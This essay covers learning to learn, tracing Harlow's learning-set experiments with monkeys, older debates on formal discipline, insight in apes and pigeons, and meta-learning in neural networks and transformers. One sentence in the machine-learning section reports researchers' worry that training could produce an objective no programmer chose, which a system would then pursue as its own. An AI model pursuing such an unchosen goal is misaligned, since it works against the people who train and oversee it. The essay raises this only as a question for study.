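# Learning to learn: Harlow's learning sets, Bateson's levels and meta-learned networks

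## The idea of learning to learn, and the terms it needs

Learning to learn means that earlier learning makes later learning faster or easier. Psychologists have studied it in people, monkeys, rats and other animals, and computer scientists try to produce it in machines under the name meta-learning. The phrase covers several different abilities, and a very simple problem can show the differences between them.

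An experimenter shows a monkey two objects it has never seen before, say a blue funnel and a wooden cube, with a raisin under one of them. The monkey may lift one object and take whatever is under it. The experimenter then sets the objects out again, sometimes swapping left and right, and the monkey chooses again. The raisin is always under the same object. After six trials, the experimenter replaces both objects with a new pair.

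On Trial 1 the monkey can only guess. Nothing about a funnel or a cube shows which one hides the raisin, so over many problems its first choices will be right about half the time. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, describes the first trial as purely a source of information, and that trial supplies all the information the monkey needs. If the raisin is under the funnel, the funnel is right for the next five trials. If the funnel is empty, the cube is right. A learner that already knew what kind of problem this was would therefore be right every time from Trial 2 onward. It would average 5.5 correct choices out of six, compared with three for blind guessing. The rule it needs is called "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating a choice that was just rewarded and switching after one that was not.

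A monkey new to the laboratory may favor the left side, or the cube, and it improves slowly over the trials. After a few hundred problems, Medin reports, monkeys that began with 50% errors on the second trial of a new problem make 10% or fewer, a result that goes back to the psychologist Harry Harlow. Trial 2 accuracy, the share of correct choices on that second trial, is the natural measure because Trial 2 is the first trial on which a monkey can use what it has learned within the problem.

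Such a monkey may have learned the answers to its earlier problems, for example that the raisin was under the funnel. That knowledge is useful only if the same funnel and cube come back. The monkey may also transfer an answer to a problem that looks similar, and reach for a blue cup because the raisin was once under a blue funnel. This is often sensible outside the laboratory, where ripe fruit of one kind tends to look alike. In a properly made series of problems, however, it gains nothing because, as Medin notes, the features that go with reward in one problem need not go with it in the next. Such transfer would show on Trial 1, as a first choice that was right more or less often than chance.

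The remaining possibility is that the monkey has become better at learning problems of this class. Then, over successive problems, its score stays at chance on Trial 1 but rises on Trial 2. This is the pattern that deserves the name learning to learn, because the monkey is no better at guessing but much better at using the result of the guess. Medin rejects the explanation that the animal has merely got used to the apparatus, because monkeys usually get extensive practice at moving objects and picking up food before the first problem.

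### Two loops

A task is a single problem with its particulars filled in, such as a certain funnel and cube with the raisin under the funnel. A class of tasks is a set of problems that share a structure but differ in their particulars. In the example, the structure is that the same one of the two objects hides the raisin on all six trials. A learner could know this structure before meeting a new problem, but not the problem's particulars.

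The inner loop is the learning that happens within one task, here from Trial 1 to Trial 6. The outer loop is the slower learning that runs across hundreds of tasks and shapes how the inner loop goes. Write *h* for what has happened so far in the present problem, and θ for whatever the learner brings to it from earlier problems. Each choice depends on both:

choice = *f*(θ, *h*)

Within a problem, *h* grows with every trial, while θ changes a little from problem to problem. One possible setting of θ is "always choose the left", which makes *h* irrelevant to the choice. With another, win-stay, lose-shift, the choice depends only on the last entry in *h*. When the outer loop works, it produces a good way of using *h*.

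Win-stay, lose-shift works well when the raisin stays with the same object. If the experimenter instead moves the raisin to the other object after every trial, the strategy picks the wrong object on every trial after the first, which is much worse than choosing at random. A way of learning fits some classes of task and fails on others, so a claim that a creature or a machine has "learned to learn" is incomplete unless it specifies the class of task.

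In an animal, the experimenter decides where to draw the line between the loops. Nobody can point to one part of a monkey's brain that holds θ and another that holds *h*, and memories of particular objects can outlast their six trials. Medin cites a case in which experimenters accidentally repeated 90 six-trial problems after a month, and young monkeys still scored above chance on the first trial. A rising score may therefore mix the first kind of gain with the last unless the objects are new.

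One can also fairly object to calling the inner loop "learning" at all. A practised monkey has one fact to pick up in each problem, and it applies a fixed rule to that fact. One could say that all the real learning took place in the outer loop, and that the animal now just applies what it knows. One could equally say that its behavior toward this funnel changes because of its experience with this funnel, which is what most people mean by learning. The choice of words matters little with two objects and one raisin, but it matters more when the tasks are richer and the learner is a machine whose inner workings can be inspected.

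### Formal discipline and its critics

The idea of learning to learn is much older than the experiments. Thomas (2017), in *"Learning to learn" in the 1940s*, traces it to the doctrine of formal discipline, which teachers held before experimental psychology existed. According to this doctrine, studying one subject strengthens the memory and so makes other subjects easier. A schoolboy who learned verse by heart, for example, would also improve his memory.

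In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James argued that a person's native retentiveness is a fixed bodily quality that exercise cannot improve, and he tested this on himself. Over eight days he learned 158 lines of a Victor Hugo poem in just under 132 minutes, or 50 seconds a line. He then spent 38 days learning the first book of *Paradise Lost*, at twenty-odd minutes a day. When he went back to Hugo, he was slower, taking 151½ minutes, or 57 seconds a line, to learn another 158 lines.

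James admitted that he was tired during the second test, and he persuaded four others to repeat the experiment. Two got faster, one hardly changed and one got slightly slower. He discounted the two improvements because those men had spent 16 and 15 days on the test verse, long enough for the test itself to give them practice. The evidence is weak either way, because only five people took part. None of them took both tests without the training in between, so we can't tell what the second scores would have been without it.

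James argued against a general faculty that grows like a muscle, but he accepted that practice can improve how people learn. Actors told him that years of learning parts had improved their ability to study a part systematically, but not their memory. A clergyman who once needed three or four days to memorize an hour-long sermon could later do it in one attentive reading. He had stopped going sentence by sentence and now took in the idea of the whole first, then its divisions. James called the actors' case "better remembering by better thinking" and counted all such gains as improvements of method. But an improved method of learning, acquired through practice at learning, is learning to learn in the sense set out above.

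James even had an instance of it. Two of his students ran the test with nonsense syllables, and the second series went considerably faster than the first, an improvement confined to one class of task. James, who had lost the record, attributed this to their getting used to nonsense syllables and set it aside as a nuisance.

The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth continued the attack in 1901, more vigorously than James in Thomas's judgment. They trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles, telling them the true area after each guess, and then tested them on other areas. For all but one of the subjects, the gain shrank when the shapes changed. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where the old and new activities have elements in common. Learning to learn could still be possible under this conclusion, because the problems in the monkey's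 series share a structure, and a habit of using the last result could be a common element like any other. Thorndike and Woodworth allowed for something close to this, namely that a person who discovers that he always guesses too low can make the same correction with a new shape.

They also added a caveat that looks important in light of the later history. Their tests measured how well people did at the second activity, which corresponds to Trial 1 with the two objects, but not how fast people improved at it. Training might leave someone no better at a new activity at first and still help them improve faster.

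By the 1930s, researchers had some evidence on speed of improvement. Thomas reproduces a curve that Ward published in 1937, based on 12 people who learned 16 lists of nonsense syllables, each until they could anticipate every syllable correctly. They needed fewer trials for later lists than for earlier ones. Robert Yerkes, who kept and studied chimpanzees for decades, observed something similar. In 1929 he and Ada Yerkes noted that over weeks or months of experiments, a chimpanzee often becomes generally better at handling new kinds of problem, beyond what it has learned about any one of them. In 1943 he suggested that a slowly rising learning curve may mislead, because the animal may be learning to learn rather than slowly learning the answer. Thomas calls Yerkes's reports anecdotes, but Yerkes did not seem to doubt the effect.

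The anthropologist Gregory Bateson and Harlow are most often linked with the idea, but neither discovered it. Thomas (2019), in *Learning to learn*, points out that neither claimed to. Bateson named it and gave it a place in a theory in 1942, but doubted that experiments on it were feasible. Harlow showed that they were, and published his main results in 1949.

### Terms from machine learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, passes the sum through a fixed curve and sends the result to the next layer. Training changes what the network computes by adjusting the weights, while the network's design stays the same.

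Gradient descent is the usual way to set them. The designers choose a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are bad. For each weight *w* the computer works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope)

With a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. Training adjusts all the weights at once in this way, and repeats the adjustment many times on new examples.

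Sometimes nobody can supply the right output, but someone can score how well things went. Reinforcement learning trains a system on that score, called the reward. The system tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to more reward more likely. The monkey also learns from a reward, the raisin.

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its characteristic part, attention, lets the calculation at each point in the sequence draw on earlier points, some more heavily than others. The prompt is the text a user supplies. The context is all the input the model has at a given moment, including the prompt and the model's output so far.

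Developers usually train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples or on a reward, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Both stages change the weights, which then stay fixed during ordinary use.

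The two-object problem can also be given to a language model as a prompt. The text describes the funnel and the cube, says that someone lifted the funnel and found a raisin, and asks for the next choice. If the model picks the funnel, but would have picked the cube had the text reported an empty funnel, then its output has changed with experience while its weights have not. Improvement of this kind is called in-context learning. It fits the earlier formula, with the weights as θ and the context as *h*. Pretraining may therefore have been the outer loop, with the model now running an inner loop of its own, though the fit alone doesn't establish this.

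That conclusion may be premature, because the model was presumably trained on text about many games and puzzles and might be recognizing a familiar kind of problem, with little learning involved. The same doubt applies to the monkey, whose accuracy on Trial 2 could come from a rule or from something simpler that produces the same choices. Bateson, who arranged learning in levels, each one a change in the level below, would also ask whether saying that the practised monkey or the transformer has moved up a level explains anything. Some researchers worry that if training can produce a learning procedure without anyone programming it, it can also produce an objective that no programmer chose, which the system would then pursue as its own. Whether that follows depends on what a learned way of learning has to contain.

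## Harlow's monkeys and the formation of learning sets

Harlow discovered learning sets partly because monkeys were expensive. *Harry Frederick Harlow*, a memoir by Sidowski and Lindsley, describes how he arrived at the University of Wisconsin in 1930 to find no animal laboratory, and set up his first primate research at the local zoo with a few tables and a test tray. Researchers who worked with rats normally used new animals for each problem. Harlow could not afford to do that with monkeys, so he gave the same animals one problem after another. Sidowski and Lindsley suggest that he might otherwise have missed learning sets, because an animal that is given only one problem has no chance to get better at solving new ones.

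He also had a theoretical reason to look. During a sabbatical at Columbia University in 1939 and 1940, he attended a seminar by the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who believed that only humans can think abstractly. Harlow was inclined to disagree. The journal received his first paper on the subject in June 1942 and published it in 1944. On the opening page, which Thomas reproduces, Harlow notes that people can choose correctly without any rewarded trials because words alone can call up a set they already have, and he asks whether other animals can form such sets. He tested six monkeys with no laboratory experience and reported that, after a preliminary series of problems, they solved most new ones with at most one error, which came from an unlucky first guess. Harlow called what carried over from pair to pair "reaction sets" and, as Thomas points out, did not use the phrase "learning set formation"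 until 1949.

### The 344 problems

The 1949 paper, which began as a lecture to the Midwestern Psychological Association in May 1948, reported a much longer series. The monkeys worked in the Wisconsin General Test Apparatus, a cage facing a tray with shallow wells for food. The experimenter lowered an opaque screen so that the monkey could not watch, put food in one well and covered the wells with the two objects. He then raised the screen and pushed the tray within reach. A one-way screen hid him while the monkey chose, so that he could not give away the answer with a glance. Thomas regards preventing accidental cues as the most important function of the apparatus.

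Harlow gave eight monkeys 344 problems, each with a new pair of objects. They had 50 trials on each of the first 32 problems, six on each of the next 200, and an average of nine on each of the last 112, or about 3,800 trials per monkey. At first they learned slowly. Rowland and McGuire, who summarize the experiment, report that accuracy over the first three trials of a problem was not significantly better than chance, and that it was only about 75% after six trials. Medin reports that accuracy on Trial 2 averaged 52% over the first eight problems. On the last 112 problems, average Trial 2 accuracy was over 90%.

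The learning curve within a problem changed in shape as well as height. On the first problems, the monkeys improved a little with each trial. On the last ones, they performed at chance on Trial 1 and close to the ceiling from Trial 2 onward. Someone who saw only the late problems might have credited the monkeys with sudden insight, an interpretation Harlow discussed at length.

To get a feel for the size of the change, suppose that a monkey uses the result of Trial 1 on some share *p* of its problems and guesses on the rest. Then

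Trial 2 accuracy = *p* + ½(1 − *p*)

By this estimate, 52% correct means a *p* of 0.04, and 90% means a *p* of 0.8. The monkeys went from almost never using the first result to using it on at least four problems in five. Real monkeys have favorite objects and sides, so they don't simply guess on the remaining problems. But a favorite is also right about half the time, so the estimate is roughly fair.

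Harlow also gave problems of this kind to children between two and five years old. They improved faster than the monkeys, but he reported that they made similar mistakes while learning.

Several simpler explanations of the monkeys' improvement fail. Every problem used new objects, and no color or shape reliably went with food, so the monkeys could not improve by remembering answers or following old preferences. The food also changed sides, so a monkey that always chose the left well would have found it only about half the time. A monkey that could smell the food or pick up cues from the experimenter would have done better than chance on Trial 1, but Harlow's monkeys did not.

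The monkeys' practice before the first problem already counts against the idea that they improved only by getting used to the testing, but an experiment that the psychologist Arthur Riopelle published in 1953 gives better evidence. Medin reports that Riopelle gave monkeys 2,000 trials on just six pairs of objects and then started them on the ordinary series. These monkeys must have been thoroughly used to the tray, the food and pushing objects, yet they did only about as well on the series as monkeys with no earlier training.

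### What kind of experience builds a set

Riopelle's monkeys practised a great deal without forming a learning set, so the amount of practice can't be what matters most. In 1966, Treichler gave monkeys 840 trials on two problems and saw only modest transfer to new ones. Medin thinks this transfer may have come from chance resemblances between particular objects.

Riopelle showed in 1955 that a monkey does not need to see a great many objects to form a learning set. He taught five untrained monkeys ten preliminary problems and then used only four objects. Four objects make six pairs, and either object in a pair can be the correct one, which gives 12 problems. Each monkey met each of these problems 18 times in scrambled order, for a total of 216, and stayed on each until it had made five correct choices in a row or used up 50 trials. When the monkeys then moved on to ordinary six-trial problems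 with new objects, their performance was excellent from the start.

The difference probably lies in how useful the old answers were. In the 1953 experiment, a monkey could do well by remembering six answers. In the 1955 experiment, the funnel might be the correct choice over the cube in one problem and the wrong choice in another, so a remembered answer was as likely to mislead as to help, and only the latest result was useful. Perhaps monkeys come to rely on the latest result when nothing else works. Chimpanzees may need even less variety. In experiments published in 1962 and 1964, Schusterman trained them on a single problem and repeatedly reversed which choice was correct. When he moved them to new pairs, they were immediately efficient on Trial 2.

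A later experiment complicates this explanation. In 1968 Riopelle and Moon gave stumptail monkeys ten six-trial problems a day. Two groups of four monkeys got seven problems with familiar pairs of objects and three with new pairs. In one group the correct object of a familiar pair always stayed the same, while in the other the experimenters assigned it at random. A control group got ten new pairs every day. All the monkeys then faced 50 problems with new objects, and the control group did significantly better than both other groups. If changing answers were enough, the group with random answers should have done as well as the control group. Varying the objects therefore also seems to help, at least for stumptail monkeys, though groups of four are very small.

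The formation of learning sets also depends on age. Harlow, Harlow and colleagues (1960), in *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning, delayed response*, compared groups of infants between 60 and 360 days old. The ability to learn a first problem improved with age and levelled off at about 150 days, but set formation was below the adult level in every group and practically absent in the youngest. Mason, Blazek and Harlow (1956), in *Learning capacities of the infant rhesus monkey*, had already reported that monkeys in their first year could form learning sets, but Sidowski and Lindsley put the real development of this ability at about 12 to 18 months. A monkey of five or six months can therefore be about as good at a first problem as a yearling and yet gain little from a long series of problems, so being able to learn single problems is not sufficient for forming a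 learning set.

### How far a set carries

Harlow followed each of the last 112 problems with a reversal. Once the monkey had learned that the food was under the funnel, the experimenter moved it under the cube without warning. A monkey that has learned the problem is bound to choose wrongly on the first trial after the switch, so the test is how it chooses next. The monkeys made many errors on the early reversals, but Rowland and McGuire report that their accuracy eventually rose to 97%.

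The win-stay, lose-shift rule already covers reversals. A monkey that finds nothing under the funnel moves to the cube, just as it would after a wrong first guess. If the monkeys had learned the rule in its general form from ordinary problems, they should have needed no further training. Medin reviews results from various primate species and concludes that training on ordinary problems helps with reversals, but that the transfer is far from complete. He suggests that a missing reward may be a clear signal to switch only for an animal that has been finding the reward reliably. Transfer in the other direction is also uneven. Schusterman's chimpanzees went from reversals to new pairs without any loss, while the Philippine and stumptail monkeys that Schrier tested in 1966 gained much less from the same kind of training. At least for the monkeys, "win-stay, lose-shift" overstates how general the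 learning set is, since they had to learn part of the rule's application separately.

Harlow also gave monkeys problems that their old habit could not solve. Six monkeys that had experience with object problems, but not with position problems, alternated between blocks of the two. In a position problem the food was always on the same side, so the monkey had to ignore the objects, which had been the only useful guide until then. Rowland and McGuire report that accuracy on the object problems dipped a little after the first position problems and then stayed high, while accuracy on the position problems improved steadily to 85%. They take this as evidence that learning sets can operate as fairly separate units, and it does show that acquiring a second set need not destroy the first.

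When the materials change but the type of problem stays the same, a learning set tends to make new learning faster but not unnecessary. In 1960 Takemura gave three monkeys 168 problems with colors, then switched them to problems with forms. Their Trial 2 accuracy on the forms started at chance but rose faster than it had with the colors. In 1962 Wilson and Wilson found small but reliable transfer between vision and touch.

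Earlier experience can also hinder learning. Rumbaugh and colleagues gave squirrel monkeys 3,000 preliminary trials in which half the choices were rewarded, regardless of what the animals chose. This slowed the later formation of a learning set, whether the monkeys had seen a single object throughout or 500 different ones. The monkeys may have learned to ignore the results of their choices, which is also a form of learning to learn, but one suited to tasks in which results carry no useful information.

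### Whether trained monkeys forget the answers

Late in the 1949 paper, Harlow wrote that after 344 problems a monkey has a general ability to learn such problems rather than 344 separate habits. He doubted that it would do much better than chance on the first trial of a series it had already learned, though he did not present this as a result. An experimenter could easily test it by bringing back old pairs and looking at Trial 1, where a monkey that has forgotten the answers will score about 50%.

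Harlow's own laboratory soon had evidence against it. In a 1956 study, Mason and colleagues accidentally repeated 90 problems after a month, and young monkeys still performed above chance on them. But these monkeys were infants and probably had only a weak learning set.

In 1959 Strong reported much better memory. According to Medin, he trained four monkeys on 72 pairs of objects, and they were still about 90% correct after intervals of 30 to 210 days. The training was unusually thorough. Lougee (1971), in *Retention of information by object discrimination learning set experienced northern bluejays*, reports that the monkeys had to get 32 of 36 trials right on a block of six problems before starting the next six, and that they reviewed all the earlier blocks after each new one. Lougee also describes the monkeys as experienced with learning sets, whereas Medin calls them naive. Strong's result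 shows that monkeys can remember dozens of answers for months, but Harlow's monkeys saw most of their problems only once, for six trials.

Zimmermann's procedure was closer to Harlow's. He gave monkeys with learning-set experience 100 six-trial problems, five a day, and then repeated the whole list every 20 days. By the sixth round they were right on 83% of first trials, even though they had worked on 99 other problems since last seeing each pair. Their accuracy fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points between the last trial of a problem in one round and its first trial in the next. Because the monkeys had already practised each problem in five earlier rounds, the 83% reflects repetition more than memory of a single exposure.

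The evidence against Harlow is strong for retention over a single day. Medin cites two experiments by Riopelle and his colleagues in which monkeys remembered answers almost perfectly for at least 24 hours after as few as six trials. Schrier and Stollnitz found much the same thing less directly. They gave experienced monkeys six problems a day, the last of which reused a pair of objects from earlier that day with the correct object switched. A monkey that had forgotten the earlier problem would have been right half the time on the first trial. These monkeys were right only 17% of the time, because they remembered the earlier problem and usually chose the object that had been correct before.

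The most careful test comes from Bessemer's 1966 doctoral dissertation, whose procedure Lougee describes. Experienced monkeys had three trials on each of eight problems, then a break, and then more trials on the same problems. They were 93% correct on the last trial before the break. On the first trial after it, they were 75% correct after a four-minute break, 68% after an hour and 65% after a day. Most of the loss thus occurred in the first four minutes, and accuracy declined slowly after that.

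Bessemer also separated the problems by how the very first choice had turned out:

| Length of break | First choice had been right | First choice had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | about 85% | about 65% |
| 1 hour | about 80% | about 58% |
| 24 hours | about 78% | about 53% |

He attributed the gap to the monkeys' preferences. On Trial 1 a monkey takes the object it likes better. If that object is correct, the monkey can forget the problem and still choose correctly the next day, because it still likes the same object. If that object is wrong, the monkey has to remember the result to avoid choosing the object again. When Bessemer showed only one object on Trial 1, so that preference had no part in the choice, the gap disappeared.

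Preference can't account for all of the apparent memory. A monkey with no memory that always chose its favorite object would be right on every problem where the favorite was rewarded and wrong on every problem where it wasn't, for an average of 50%. A weaker preference would narrow the gap between the two kinds of problem but leave the average at 50%. Bessemer's monkeys averaged 65% after a day, so they had kept some memory of the results, though much less than one would infer from the 78% alone.

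Harlow's claim was therefore too strong, though he was right that experienced monkeys forget a good deal. They remember many answers for a day and, with repetition, for weeks or months. Schrier and Stollnitz's monkeys evidently had both a general ability to learn new problems and memories of particular answers, so the ability need not replace the memories, as Harlow's picture might suggest.

The ability also lasts. Lougee cites a 1952 experiment in which Braun, Patton and Barnes trained rhesus monkeys on 515 problems, then gave them new ones after an eight-week break. Before the break, the monkeys were about 90% correct on Trials 2 and 3. Afterwards, they scored about 83% on the first 16 problems and 97% on the next 16. They had lost little of the learning set in eight weeks, while Bessemer's monkeys had lost much of a single answer within four minutes. The comparison somewhat favours the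 set, because the monkeys had practised it on 515 problems and had only three trials to learn each answer.

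## Whether insight is the product of earlier learning

By the end of Harlow's series of problems, his monkeys solved new ones so fast that they seemed to see the answer. Psychologists called this kind of solution "insight", a term they associated with Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees. They often treated insight as the opposite of learning by trial and error, but Harlow argued that his monkeys had acquired it through trial and error.

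### Köhler's apes and Thorndike's boxes

Köhler did most of his experiments in the first half of 1914 at a research station for apes on Tenerife. In each experiment that *The Mentality of Apes* (Köhler, 1925) describes, something blocks the direct way to the food, but a roundabout way is open and the animal can in principle see the whole situation. *'Insight' in the pigeon* (Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues, 1984) retells the best-known case. A banana hung out of reach in the corner of a room, and a small crate stood about 2.5 metres from the spot below the banana. Six chimpanzees jumped for the banana in vain. One of them paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate to about half a metre from the spot, sprang up and tore the banana down.

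Köhler used "insight" to mean a solution based on understanding how the parts of a situation fit together, for instance that a crate would bring the animal closer to the banana. Nobody can observe this understanding directly, so he relied on the form of the behavior. In an insightful solution, the animal acts suddenly, often after a pause, and works directly toward the goal without stopping.

Edward Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911) describes animal learning very differently, as learning by "trial and accidental success". The animal tries various acts until one happens to work. The satisfaction that follows strengthens the connection between the situation and that act, while the connections with unsuccessful acts weaken, so the successful act tends to come sooner on later trials. The animal need not understand why it works. One of Thorndike's three cebus monkeys took 36 minutes to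 open a box with a swinging bar across its door, and soon needed only about five seconds. When Thorndike added a second bar, the monkey turned the first one 13 times before it tried the other, which suggests that it had not worked out how a bar holds a door shut.

The two accounts seemed incompatible, although the two men had studied different species and given them different tasks. If animals can only try things until something works, no chimpanzee should walk up to a crate and immediately put it to a new use. If one does, at least one animal solves problems by a process that Thorndike had found no trace of in cats, dogs or monkeys. But at least one of Thorndike's tasks gave monkeys no chance to show insight, because they couldn't see the mechanism. To open the box, a monkey had to pull a piece of wood at the back, which was tied to a bolt on the door at the front.

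Köhler thought he could study whether apes behave intelligently without first settling the theoretical dispute. He quoted Thorndike's remark that no act of his cats and dogs "even seemed due to reasoning", and pointed out that anyone who can say this already knows what such an act would look like. The question is therefore about the apes' behavior. Someone who believes that all behavior comes from simple associations can accept that apes behave intelligently, and then try to explain this by association.

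Köhler was also cautious about drawing conclusions from a single performance. In a preliminary test, he hung a basket of fruit from the roof on a string. The string ran through a ring to a tree, where a loop held it on the stump of a branch. A male called Sultan first drummed on a wall and tried to contact the other apes. Then he suddenly climbed to the loop and pulled the string until a banana fell out, and later until the string broke. Sultan evidently used the connection between the string and the basket, but he never slipped the loop off the stump, which would have been the best solution. Köhler admitted that he could not tell whether Sultan had meant to break the string.

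Sultan knew the basket from his feeding times. He also had help with a more famous problem, joining two bamboo sticks to reach some bananas. According to the publisher's summary of Köhler's book, Köhler had first put his fingers into the end of one stick as a hint. Most of the apes were four to seven years old during the experiments, and nobody had a full record of what they had already learned.

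### Harlow's argument

Harlow had such a record for his monkeys. In 1944, as Thomas notes, he had written that practised monkeys learned new pairs "insightfully" in the terminology of Gestalt psychology, the school to which Köhler belonged. In 1949 he went further and claimed that animals can gradually learn insight. That year he and the psychologist Margaret Kuenne Harlow published "Learning to Think" in *Scientific American*, where they treated trial and error and insight as phases of one continuous process. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

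1. A monkey solves new problems suddenly, after one informative trial, only late in its training.
2. Earlier, the same monkey solved problems of the same kind gradually and with many errors.
3. Its performance changed continuously between these two stages.
4. Therefore, apparent insight is a late stage of ordinary learning.

The conclusion that insight is the product of earlier learning can mean that an animal would not have solved the problem suddenly without the right earlier learning. It can also mean that insight consists entirely of earlier learning, with no further process at work when the animal finds the solution. Harlow's results support the first claim much better than the second.

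Harlow's learning curves show that sudden solutions came late in training. This may explain one of Thorndike's negative results. He taught his monkeys that one signal meant food and another meant none. After several such pairs, they didn't compare the signals in a new pair and act on the difference, which Thorndike counted as evidence that they could not reason. Harlow's monkeys would have performed much the same after several pairs.

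Harlow also had good evidence that the same animals had once been slow, but it is less clear that they ever faced the kind of problem Köhler had in mind. Norman Maier and Theodore Schneirla object in their textbook *Principles of Animal Psychology* (1964) that Köhler's methods permit insight while Harlow's exclude it. The objection has force, because learning to use one piece of information quickly is quite different from finding a new use for a crate. Harlow's monkeys had to guess first and then only had to use the result, whereas Köhler's chimpanzees could see the crate, the banana and the distance between them before they moved.

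Harlow later extended his claim, writing in 1959 that concepts such as triangularity and number "evolve only from" learning sets, and that insightful learning of this sort also appears in oddity problems (quoted in Thomas, 2012, *Harlow, Harry*). In an oddity problem the animal must choose the one item that differs from the rest, so an animal with the concept can be right on the first trial. In 1998 Bailey and Thomas gave three rats 60 such problems, using ping-pong balls with food odors, two alike and one different. Thomas reports that the rats averaged 87% correct on Trial 2 of problems 16 to 30 but stayed at chance on the first trials of new problems. They had learned to identify the correct odor quickly, but without using the fact that it was always the odd one. A learning set can therefore form without the insight that would let an animal choose correctly on the first trial.

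The improvement may also have been less continuous than the smooth curve suggests. Harlow's percentages were averages over eight monkeys. If each monkey had jumped from guessing to nearly perfect choices at a different point in the series, the average would still have risen gradually. Even a smooth curve from a single monkey would not prove that it solved early and late problems in the same way. A child learning multiplication gets faster gradually as she recalls more answers and counts out fewer, but recalling and counting are different procedures.

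### Supplying the missing history

If insight depends on earlier learning, an experimenter should be able to produce it by supplying that learning. Herbert Birch tried this in 1945 with six young captive chimpanzees, which had to rake in food that lay beyond their reach. Only two succeeded within half an hour. One had often used sticks before, and the other apparently found the solution by accident. Birch then let the animals play with sticks for three days. When he tested them again, all six got the food quickly.

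Because the chimpanzees had not practised the test during those three days, they had probably learned something more general, such as that a stick extends the reach of an arm. But Birch had no comparison group that was retested after three days without sticks, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the problem a second time.

Epstein and colleagues had much more control over what their animals learned. They chose pigeons because pigeons don't normally push boxes or climb on them to reach things, and they taught 11 birds different parts of the solution to Köhler's problem. In the full version of the training, a bird learned to push a small cardboard box toward a green spot, which the experimenters moved around the base of the chamber wall. In separate sessions, with the box fixed in place under a toy banana, the bird learned to climb up and peck the banana. It also spent time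 alone with the banana out of reach until it stopped jumping and flying at the banana. No bird got food for pushing the box toward the banana.

For the test, the experimenters hung the banana 41 cm above the floor, put the box elsewhere and removed the spot.

| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing toward a spot, climbing and pecking, no flying at the banana | 4 | All solved the problem, three of them quickly and one after 24 minutes |
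| The same, but without the training against flying | 1 | Flew and jumped at the banana for several minutes, then solved the problem after about 7 minutes |
| Pecking but not climbing | 2 | Neither solved it |
| Climbing and pecking but not pushing | 2 | Neither pushed the box |
| Climbing and pecking, and pushing without a target | 2 | Both pushed aimlessly, and one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |

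Epstein (1987) reports in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* that the three quick birds solved the problem in about one to two minutes. They stretched toward the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, they began pushing the box toward the banana, corrected its course, stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. The bird that needed 24 minutes spent the first 20 under bright film lights and succeeded within four minutes after the lights were dimmed.

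These performances meet Köhler's criteria of suddenness, directness and continuity, and the comparison groups show which parts of the training mattered. Most groups had only one or two birds, so the estimates of speed are rough, but the failures are informative. Birds that had learned to push the box without a target did not start aiming it at the banana, so familiarity with the box was not enough.

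Epstein and colleagues explain the solution as a combination of two trained behaviors. At first the banana and the box prompt competing behaviors, which makes the bird look puzzled. Stretching toward the banana goes unrewarded, so the bird stops doing it and pushes the box instead. By pushing the box near the banana, it recreates the sight that prompted climbing and pecking in training, so it stops and climbs. A later experiment fits this explanation. Epstein taught one pigeon to peck the banana, stand on the box, open a door and push the box toward targets, but never showed it the box under the banana. When he put the box behind the door and hung the banana out of reach, the bird solved the problem in just under four minutes, but the gap in its training made it clumsy. It climbed the box too early, halfway across the chamber, and later pushed it past the banana and back several times.

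The pigeon results strongly support the claim that insight depends on earlier learning. They also count against the route Harlow described, because these birds had not worked slowly through earlier problems of the same kind. They had learned the component acts and combined them in the test. A sudden solution can thus come either from long practice with one class of problem or from a new combination of separate skills.

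### When the history seems too thin

Some animals have solved problems suddenly without any obvious preparation. In 2007 Mendes, Hanus and Call showed five orangutans a peanut floating too far down a tube to reach. On the first trial, all five fetched water in their mouths from a drinker and spat it into the tube until the peanut rose within reach. They needed about three mouthfuls on average. The orangutans surely knew about drinking and spitting, but nobody had taught them to raise a peanut with water.

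Later tests did not consistently reproduce the result. In 2011 Hanus and colleagues gave the problem to chimpanzees and gorillas, and none solved it. When they tested other groups, about 20% of the chimpanzees succeeded but none of the orangutans did. The researchers suspected that some of the apes were so used to drinking from the drinker that they did not think of using its water for anything else. If so, earlier learning can prevent insight as well as make it possible.

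A 2018 experiment with crows more closely resembles Sultan's joining of two sticks. Von Bayern and colleagues gave eight New Caledonian crows pieces that were too short to reach some food but could be fitted together. Four of the crows joined them without training, and one made tools of three and four pieces when it needed them. New Caledonian crows use tools in the wild, so these birds already had experience with sticks. But that general experience is much less specific than the pigeons' training, and direct reward for joining pieces can't explain the first time a crow did it.

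Any adult animal has handled objects and moved toward food, so a defender of Harlow can always find some relevant earlier experience. The claim that insight comes from earlier learning is therefore hard to refute, but it is uninformative unless someone specifies which experience is needed and shows that animals without it fail, as Epstein and colleagues did.

Sudden success can also have a simpler cause than insight. Some birds will pull up food that hangs from a perch on a string, stepping on each length of string before they pull again, sometimes almost as soon as they try. *Animal Cognition* (2013), a commentary in *Current Biology*, notes that this behavior may depend on immediate visual feedback, with no planning. Each pull brings the food visibly closer, which rewards the bird for pulling again. Taylor, Knaebe and Gray tested this in 2012 by coiling the string on a flat surface, so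 that the first pulls did not bring the food closer. All but one of their New Caledonian crows failed to get the food even once, which suggests that the usual quick solution involves less planning than it appears to.

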